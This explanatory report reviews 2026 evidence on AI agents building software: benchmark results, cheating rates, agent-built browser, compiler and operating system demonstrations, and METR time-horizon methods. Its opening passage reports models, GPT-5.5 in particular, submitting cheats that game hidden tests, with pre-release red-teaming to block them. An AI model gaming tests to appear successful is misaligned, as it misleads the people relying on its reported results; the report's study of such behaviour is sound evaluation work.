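If the tests had accepted every cheat, GPT-5.5's pass rate would have risen by an average of 26 points across its two harnesses, enough to put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Before release, the team told agents to look for ways to cheat and blocked 12 that they found. Many benchmarks have weaker protection. Desai and colleagues cite a study in which more than 15% of the tasks in five similar benchmarks had tests that an agent could cheat.

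Finding no cheats among the passing attempts doesn't prove that every pass was honest. A cheat that passed the tests and left no trace in the record would look like a normal success, so the researchers call their cheating rates lower bounds. But the cheating they found can only have lowered the scores. If GPT-5.5 submitted cheats in about a quarter of its attempts in Codex, its 12% overall pass rate would be about 16% among honest attempts. Treating 16% as its score without cheating assumes that it cheated at random, but it more likely cheated on projects it was already failing.

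### Twelve business applications

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) covers the product clones that the failure analysis left out. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers. The study tested eight models on 12 tasks based on business applications such as Shopify, Notion and Calendly. Each model tried every task three times in Terminus, for a total of 288 attempts.

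The specification describes the required requests and responses in detail and leaves the architecture to the agent. Hidden tests, between 39 and 187 per application, determine half the score, and a browser agent determines the other half.

| Model | Hidden tests | Browser agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 67% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 70% | 65% | 67% |
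| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 20% | 27% |

These scores are much higher than SWE-Marathon's because Mercor gives partial credit and averages the two halves instead of taking the lower one. GPT-5.5's clones of HubSpot, which manages customer records, passed about 85% of the hidden tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users could not reach many of the features. Averaging gives them a score of about 50% instead of 14%.

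GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. Some of its features appeared to work on screen, but the stored data was wrong or had not changed. A customer trying out the application would probably accept it.

Across all models, the applications passed 79% of the tests for login, 53% for creating and editing records, 50% for simultaneous use, and 43% for rules about time. Each task centers on one deliberately difficult capability, such as checkout in the Shopify task. Mercor reports that Shopify clones scored 72% on basic features but only 8% on simultaneous checkout.

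That comparison exaggerates the gap because Mercor's chart compares each application's best group of tests with its worst, which would show a gap for any application with uneven results. For Zapier, HubSpot and Notion, the low figures of 0%, 0% and 2% are identical to the results for interface tests, so they may not measure the core logic. Mercor and Abundant AI also have a commercial interest in showing that models still need expert-made training material.

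The counts of specific faults are better evidence. Each application had 24 attempts, three by each model:

| Clone of | Fault | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Notion | accepts a malformed date or an invalid choice | 23 |
| Shopify | sells the last item to two customers | 22 |
| Calendly | offers an hour that doesn't exist when the clocks go forward | 18 |
| Figma | lets users open other people's private workspaces | 18 |
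| Rippling | miscalculates leave when an employee reaches a seniority threshold | 17 |
| Calendly | lets two people book the same slot | 16 |

The stronger models made these mistakes too. The top four built 12 of the 24 Shopify clones, and at least 10 of those 12 sold the last item twice, even if all 12 clones by the weaker models did as well.

The Shopify fault arises when two customers pay at almost the same moment. The program checks the stock for the first customer and finds one item. Before recording that sale, it checks for the second customer, finds the same item, and confirms both orders. The usual fix is to lock the stock record so that the second check waits until the first sale is complete. One person clicking through the shop would never see the problem, and a developer who didn't already know about it would have little reason to test for it.

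Three quarters of the Figma clones exposed private work, so such faults may well be common among applications that score highly on Vibe Code Bench, where overly loose permissions rarely lower the score.

Mercor's results also separate models that score similarly on Vibe Code Bench. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were about six points apart on version 1.1 of that benchmark but are 46 points apart in Mercor's results. The two evaluations use different harnesses and applications, but Mercor's specifications also require more of the logic that a short customer description leaves out.

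### FrontierSWE and the models of late 2026

Several stronger models have come out since these tests. FrontierSWE, a similar benchmark from the company Proximal, gives some idea of the progress. When its first version came out in spring 2026, Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost every one.

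According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the second version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. In one, the agent rewrites the version-control program git in the language Zig. Others involve training a weather forecasting model or decoding speech from brain recordings, so only part of the benchmark concerns building programs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores from November:

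| Model | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% |

These scores include partial credit and are averaged over five attempts per task, so they aren't comparable to SWE-Marathon's 26%. A model could score about 70% by completing 24 of the 34 tasks perfectly, or by getting 70% on every task without finishing any.

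The setup also affects scores. The official leaderboard runs every model in Proximal's own simple harness. The November figures come from coverage of a model launch, and Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish coding scores with little information about the harness or method.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 13.6 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which came out only about two months earlier. Fable 5.2 would very likely score above 26% on SWE-Marathon, but an average score can't show how many of those projects it would finish with every test passing.

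## A compiler, a web browser and an operating system built by teams of agents

SWE-Marathon limited every attempt to ten hours or less. In three demonstrations in 2026, companies let teams of agents work for a week or more on some of the most complex kinds of software.

| | Browser | C compiler | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January, by Cursor | February, by Anthropic | November, by Anthropic |
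| Main model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | about 2,000 at the peak | 16 | more than 1,000 |
| Time | about a week | two weeks | eight days |
| Cost | probably millions of dollars | just under $20,000 | not reported |
| Code | 1 to 3 million lines | 100,000 lines | not reported |

### Cursor's browser

FastRender, a browser from the coding-tools company Cursor, began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, one of its engineers. Willison (2026) interviewed him about it in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin chose a browser because it is very complex but well specified, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right. Single agents made good progress, so Cursor turned the experiment into a research project of about three weeks to study how large teams of agents work together. Lin says the company never meant to compete with Chrome.

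Planning agents divided the work into tasks, and worker agents carried them out. According to Cursor, the workers didn't coordinate with each other or take the wider project into account. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. One large machine ran about 300 agents. Lin split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instruction and machine, so the browser didn't come from a single instruction. Once a run had started, though, Lin could stop it but not redirect it.

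At the peak, the agents saved thousands of changes an hour. They rarely edited the same code at the same time, because the planners gave them separate areas. The harness also let them submit code that briefly broke the program, since requiring perfect code every time could have delayed the whole team. Lin says the errors did not accumulate, because agents usually fixed them within a few changes.

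The agents had several ways to check their work. The project folder contained the official web standards, and the agents compared screenshots of their pages with correct versions. They wrote the browser in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code. Browsers also have large public test suites, and Willison (2026) points out in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that these make a browser an easier target than its complexity suggests.

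In Lin's demonstration, the browser loaded Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, all usable but a little slow. One agent had switched off JavaScript because others were still writing that part of the browser. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, 2026).

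The project used trillions of tokens. Outside estimates put the cost at several million dollars at list prices.

### The dispute over "from scratch"

Truell announced three million lines of code and a rendering engine written "from-scratch", as Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* reports. Cursor's own post gave a figure of just over one million lines. Developers who opened the code soon found existing components that did several of the jobs on Truell's list:

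| Part of the engine | Existing component in the project |
|---|---|
| Reading HTML | html5ever |
| Page layout | Taffy, for two of the layout methods |
| Shaping text | HarfBuzz |
| Drawing | Skia |
| Running JavaScript | QuickJS, alongside the agents' own unfinished engine |

The agents chose almost all of these themselves. Lin never told them which parts to write and which to borrow. Lin believes one agent added QuickJS to avoid waiting for others that were still building the JavaScript engine. The agents copied Taffy into the project and modified it, and Lin said a newer version of the browser would drop it.

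Truell's description was wrong about important parts of the engine. It used the html5ever library to read HTML and the Taffy library to arrange it on the page, and both tasks are central to a browser engine. HarfBuzz and Skia are weaker grounds for complaint, because browser developers commonly use libraries for fonts and drawing.

Some critics went too far in the other direction. One commenter discussing The Register's *When AI 'builds a browser,' check the repo before believing the hype* (2026) wrote that the millions of lines ended in a single call to Servo, an open-source browser engine also written in Rust. Another commenter looked through the code and found no such call. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents had neither copied an existing engine nor merely connected components, but he objected that they had produced a uniquely bad design.

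Terzian, writing on Hacker News as polyglotfacto, gave an example. A browser runs a page's scripts as a series of tasks, and after each task it must finish any small jobs the task has queued. The HTML standard treats redrawing the page as one of these tasks, but a comment in FastRender's code describes redrawing as following its own schedule, so the design leaves out a step the standard requires. The agents misread the standard even though they had it in their project folder. Screenshots were unlikely to reveal the mistake because it affects when scripts run, not how a still page looks.

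Terzian concludes that people must design the architecture and review the code, and that unsupervised AI cannot write a browser engine "or any other complex software". The example supports the criticism of FastRender, but one project built with January's models can't support a claim about all complex software. Anthropic's compiler, announced a few weeks later, is a partial counterexample.

The number of lines doesn't indicate quality either. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted by Red Hot Cyber, called the code bloated and said that Servo and another engine, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each. A programmer annoyed by the publicity then built a small browser in three days with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes the result, which displays HTML and CSS with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries,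 though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Displaying simple pages evidently doesn't require thousands of agents or a million lines, although the two browsers have different features and the programmer guided the agent throughout.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes asking agents for a C compiler written in Rust that could compile Linux. He also specified that it should work for several kinds of processor, need no outside libraries, and use a particular internal representation of the code that makes optimization easier. The agents had to work out how to do this.

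The harness was a simple loop. When one agent finished, the harness started another in a fresh workspace with the same written instructions. Sixteen of these loops ran in parallel, for almost 2,000 sessions at about $10 each. The team had no planner. An agent claimed a task by saving a text file with the task's name, and if another agent had already claimed it, the shared repository forced the second agent to choose a different one. Each agent started with no memory, so agents were instructed to keep detailed notes for their successors.

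Carlini gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and others improved the programs it produced, criticized the design or wrote documentation.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler has clear limits, hence the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that step must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC, the standard open-source compiler, compiles this code instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable,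 and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration video. The compiled programs also run slowly, and even with every optimization on, the compiler's code is less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off.

Carlini tried hard to remove these limits but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking code that had worked. So more sessions with that model probably would not have helped much.

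Outsiders could check these claims because Anthropic published the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code. That is doubtful here, because the code of GCC and Clang is public and was very likely in the model's training data.

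### How tests and GCC guided the agents

Carlini writes that most of the effort went into the agents' tests, workspace and feedback. If a test was wrong, the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini therefore collected good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes, and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features often broke old ones, Carlini added an automatic check on every change.

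The tests also had to suit a language model. They printed only a few lines, because long output fills the model's limited working memory. Agents tended to spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but samples differed between agents so that the team still covered all the tests.

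While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Linux was harder to share out because it is one large program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work, so the team was no better than a single agent. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a source of correct answers:

1. The test program compiles most of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, with GCC. It picks these files at random and compiles the rest with the agents' compiler.
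2. If the resulting kernel works, the bug is not in the files that the agents' compiler handled.
3. If it fails, the test program hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows the search.

If the agents' compiler gets one of 100 files wrong, halving the suspect group each time finds that file in about seven rounds. Because each agent received a different random selection of files, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents later also had to search for faulty pairs.

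Like MirrorCode's approach, this method doesn't work for a new kind of program, because it needs a finished compiler that can take over any part of the job.

The agents wrote the compiler, but a person who understood both compilers and language models well built most of the system that identified their errors. Carlini doesn't say how many hours that work took, and the $20,000 covers only the model's use. "Without human intervention" accurately describes the individual sessions, but not the two weeks as a whole.

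### An operating system in eight days

For the third demonstration, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 *subagents*, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. According to Hindustan Times, the subagents wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. The resulting system starts up on a laptop, runs on its own kernel and has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. It has an installer, asks users to log in, displays windows, stores files permanently and includes Claude.

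If the description is accurate, this is the most ambitious of the three projects. A mistake in a kernel can crash the whole machine, and drivers have to work with real hardware, whose faults are often hard to reproduce. This project also has the least public evidence. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026), a Russian report on the announcement, notes that Anthropic had not released the source code or an installable copy, or said which laptop it used or how much memory the system needs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how secure the system is, how often it crashes, or whether the agents borrowed existing components. People discovered FastRender's borrowed components only because Cursor had published the code.

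It is also unclear how much people contributed. CNews writes that the engineer only set the task. Truell's announcement also omitted many details, and Carlini's detailed account shows that a run without human intervention can require a lot of preparation. Anthropic may have built a similar set of tests for the operating system, or Fable 5.2 may have written its own.

AI-written operating systems could already start up and open windows. In March 2026, a programmer using the name Viralcode released Vib-OS, which CNews describes as generated entirely with AI. It has a desktop like that of macOS and can run games. *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, by msuiche, describes a smaller system, a kernel of about 5,000 lines that Claude Fable 5 wrote in 38 minutes. The kernel starts up and passes its own tests, but msuiche warns that the model wrote those tests, so passing them doesn't show that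 the kernel is correct.

The result of another Anthropic project is much easier to trust. According to the newsletter thezvi, a team of 1,000 agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A small, well-tested program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to rely on the agents' judgment. No comparable check exists for an operating system, because there is no complete formal statement of what it should do.

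### What a demonstration shows that a benchmark does not

A demonstration gives evidence of the most that agents can do. Before February 2026, people could reasonably doubt that agents could write a compiler capable of building Linux. One working example showed that they could, despite its flaws. Most benchmarks can't test this limit because they have to cover many models and many tasks, which makes $20,000 per attempt too expensive.

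But a single success doesn't show how often agents succeed. Suppose a team of agents has a 5% chance of completing some project. A company that tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the company announces only the successful attempt, readers can't tell whether the system works every time. Companies also choose which project to show, and both the browser and the compiler were unusually well suited to agents because they had detailed standards and large test suites.

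Carlini's account is the most informative about failures. He gave the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series, and most could barely produce a working compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program. The results show progress between models, but not how often Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed if it repeated the project.

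The cost of one successful run can also understate the average cost of a success, because it leaves out failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20,000 and a quarter of them succeed, a working compiler costs $80,000 on average, not counting the time people spend preparing the tests.

SWE-Marathon's compiler task turns Carlini's demonstration into a measurement by giving every model the same conditions and several attempts. Its budget is much smaller than his, so the results may not show what an agent might achieve in two weeks.

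The two kinds of evidence can seem to favor different models. Claude Fable 5.2 directed the team that built the operating system, but thezvi lists its ProgramBench score as 85.6%, below Claude Opus 5.5's 91.2%. Both figures are too high to be resolved rates and are probably a more lenient measure, such as the average share of tests passed. Fable 5.2 may be better at directing a huge project and slightly worse at copying a small program exactly. Opus 5.5 might also have been able to direct the operating system project, since a single demonstration by another model can't rule that out.

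### Whether a team is worth its cost

None of the three demonstrations compared a team with a single agent on the same task, so none shows that a team was necessary. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes an experiment from October that made such a comparison. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built the 50 applications of Vibe Code Bench, which scores each application by the share of its workflows that pass. Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team, with up to five subagents at once, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort.

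| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 min |

The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Most of the extra cost came from repeated input, because each subagent has its own record of the work.

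Only GPT-6 Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant. If teams made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 200 experiments (p = 0.005). Testing four settings makes a chance result more likely, but multiplying the probability by four to correct for this still gives only 2%, so the gain is probably real.

The other three results don't rule out a benefit from teams. For Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Its single agents already scored around 90%, so a team had little room to improve, and some of the missing points may be grading errors.

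Raising a single agent's effort or switching models improved the score more than using a team did. Maximum effort raised a single GPT-6 Sol agent's score by 11.4 points, though it cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Switching to a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort was better still. It scored 91.5% for $4.08, while GPT-6 Sol's best team scored 90.4% for more than twice the price.

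The two leaders organized their teams differently. GPT-6 Sol divided the application among its subagents within minutes, had them work at the same time, and tested the result itself. Claude Opus 5.5 usually wrote down how the parts should fit together first, then ran builders and testers one group after another, which is why its teams took longer than its single agents. Similarly, 16 of Carlini's agents achieved no more than one on Linux until the comparison with GCC let them work on separate bugs.

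The experiment can't show whether an operating system needs 1,000 agents. A single agent could finish most of these web applications in about an hour or less, so five helpers could save little time. Dividing the work could help far more on a project that would take one agent months, if the parts are independent enough. A direct test would give one agent and a large team the same budget for a project of that size.

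## How the results compare with the time skilled programmers need

Someone deciding whether to give a project to an agent needs to know how long a skilled programmer would take and what they would charge. Most benchmarks for building programs don't provide this information because nobody has timed a person on their tasks. Timing people is expensive. At $100 an hour, a single attempt at a two-week project costs $8,000, and the person might not finish.

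### Recorded times, estimates and recollections

A *human baseline* is a recorded time or score from someone who did the task. METR has collected many of these for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For some tasks, however, METR has only an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

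An expert's estimate is much cheaper than timing a programmer, but it can leave out the hours a programmer would spend on approaches that fail. SWE-bench Verified includes such estimates, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they understate how long outside contractors would need for the easier problems.

Researchers can also ask people how long a past project took, as METR did for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, which someone looking only at the finished code could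 easily miss.

| Benchmark | Human times |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon tasks | recorded for most, estimated for the rest |
| SWE-bench Verified | estimated |
| MirrorCode | estimated |
| SWE-Marathon | estimated by the task writers |
| NanoGPT speedrun | recalled by two contributors and estimated by a model |
| Vibe Code Bench, NL2Repo-Bench, Zero2Repo, ProgramBench | none |

Estimates by a model deserve the most caution when nobody checks them against a person's memory. In *AI #196*, thezvi mentions that Eli Tyre built software over two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours of screen time. Claude Fable estimated that the same software would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. That would make Tyre 100 times as fast, but the only evidence for the 7,000 hours is the model's guess. The $500,000 is a saving only if Tyre would otherwise have paid it.

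### What the gotree comparison depends on

The comparison between MirrorCode's best-known result and human work depends heavily on the estimate of human time. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The table uses an assumed 40-hour week and rate of $100 an hour, and includes six weeks as an intermediate value.

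| Human time | Hours | Agent is faster by | Human cost | Human cost ÷ $251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 80 | 6 times | $8,000 | 32 |
| 6 weeks | 240 | 17 times | $24,000 | 96 |
| 17 weeks | 680 | 49 times | $68,000 | 271 |

The agent is between 6 and 49 times faster than skilled programmers, and the range comes entirely from the estimate of how long the programmers need. The difference is larger in calendar time because the agent works through nights and weekends. Two weeks contain 336 hours, which is 24 times the agent's 14 hours, and 17 weeks contain 2,856 hours, which is 204 times the agent's total.

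The conclusion about cost is safer than the one about speed. At $100 an hour, $251 buys two and a half hours of a programmer's time, so the agent would still be cheaper even if the lowest estimate were 30 times too high, but it would no longer be faster if that estimate were six times too high.

But $251 covers only one run of the model, not the time someone spends checking the result. If an engineer spends 20 hours checking it, the total rises to $2,251, and a human rebuild costs 4 to 30 times as much, instead of 32 to 271 times.

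Cost comparisons can sometimes work without a human baseline. Each Vibe Code Bench application costs about $22 to generate with Claude Fable 5.2, which would pay for 13 minutes of a programmer's time at about $100 an hour. Nobody builds a web application with a database, user accounts and a news feed by hand that quickly. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000, which would pay for about 200 hours at the same rate. A programmer would need to write 500 lines an hour to finish its 100,000 lines in that time. Neither calculation includes the time people spend finding and fixing the remaining faults, which could easily cost more than the model.

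Low success rates also reduce agents' speed advantage. SWE-Marathon's tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents get at most ten, so any attempt that passes is at least four times as fast as the estimate. The best agent passed 26% of the time in June 2026. If every attempt had a 26% chance of passing, a success would take almost four attempts on average. Four ten-hour attempts run one after another would take 40 hours, which equals the shortest human estimate. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same amount of money.

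### Where people are still the cheaper choice

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate the *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which hiring people is better value than running agents. The Decoder reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, assuming their time costs $150 an hour. METR let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

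This seems to conflict with the gotree result, where the agent was far cheaper on a much larger job, but the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Gotree's agent had a complete example to copy and could always find out what was still wrong. The speedrun's agents needed new ideas because they started from code that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas but found many of them unoriginal. Building a program from a description usually falls between these two kinds of work.

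### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR calculates a model's time horizon rather than comparing hours on a single project. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability.

The original study had 170 tasks. The shortest took people a second or so, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a script to convert data between two formats took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom graphics-chip code took eight hours. Kwa and colleagues timed people, had 13 models attempt the tasks, and fitted a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to zero) to each model's results:

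P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

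Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and β = 0.6:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |

The 80% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%. The odds there are 4 to 1, so the task must be shorter than the 50% horizon by ln 4 / β doublings:

1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about 5

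The agent's 80% horizon is therefore only about 1 hour 37 minutes, roughly a fifth of its eight-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models. A second invented agent with the same eight-hour horizon but a steeper curve, β = 1.2, would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 35 minutes, so it would be much better for someone who needs dependable results.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. His objection matters to anyone who expects a working program from one instruction. Extending the first agent's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about two and a half minutes, but that number depends heavily on the curve's exact shape. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

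A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed attempt would have helped only in the mixed third.

The horizon also measures tasks by how long a person would need, not by how long an agent works. MirrorCode's 19-day run doesn't imply a 19-day horizon, since a slow agent can spend days on a task that a person would finish in hours. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent can write many of gotree's commands separately, so the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks can't serve as Claude Opus 4.7's time horizon.

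### The newest measurements and the shortage of long tasks

The table combines figures from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
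| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled twice in six months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the lower end the horizon would not have doubled once since GPT-5. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement is.

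In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus gives the result as up to 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of four hours.

The interval is so wide at the top because METR had few tasks that the model failed. Estimating where success falls to 50% requires results on both sides of that point. An agent that succeeds at nearly every task could have a horizon just above the longest tasks or far beyond them. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed, so horizon estimates for the best models depend most on the least certain measurements.

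METR agrees with the criticism that its tasks are too short. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The next version added tasks, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that few of them are still too hard for the latest models. METR's staff have said that money isn't the main obstacle. Long, self-contained tasks are hard to design, and even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several years of researchers' work.

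METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The update can cover longer tasks partly because it estimates how long people would need for them instead of using recorded times.

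Newer models have probably passed 16 hours. Naam cites a projection by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated from the earlier relationship between time horizons and a general index of ability, and did not time anyone on tasks of that length.

### Whether the curve and the human times are right

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), one of two reanalyses that tested METR's method in autumn 2026, dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some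 of the rapid early progress on METR's chart was easier to achieve than it looks, while more recent gains have come on the harder part of the scale.

ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, but just 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues recorded on the longer tasks succeeded. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finish, so the averages may be too low. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

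The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long or too short by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by the same factor and the rate of growth stays the same. The trend is therefore much better established than any model's horizon in hours. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

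### Which skilled programmer

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. They get the same instructions as the agent and try to finish quickly. But they have never seen the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says its times are probably longer than an expert would need.

When METR tested people on a few repairs to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor nine hours would take a maintainer between 30 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes. An agent that needs one hour is nine times as fast as the contractor but may be slower than the maintainer.

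Familiarity probably matters less for a from-scratch build, since there is no existing code to know. But someone who has already written two compilers will finish a third much sooner than a programmer of equal general skill who has never written one. Epoch AI's range for gotree may reflect this, since a bioinformatician who uses such tools every day would already know most of the required behavior.

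Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results because the tasks are unrealistic and the timed people are a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. The first complaint is partly right. METR scores its tasks automatically, the tasks involve no other people, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on tidy ones. A biased sample could make every horizon wrong by some factor, but it would not easily produce steady growth from seconds to hours.

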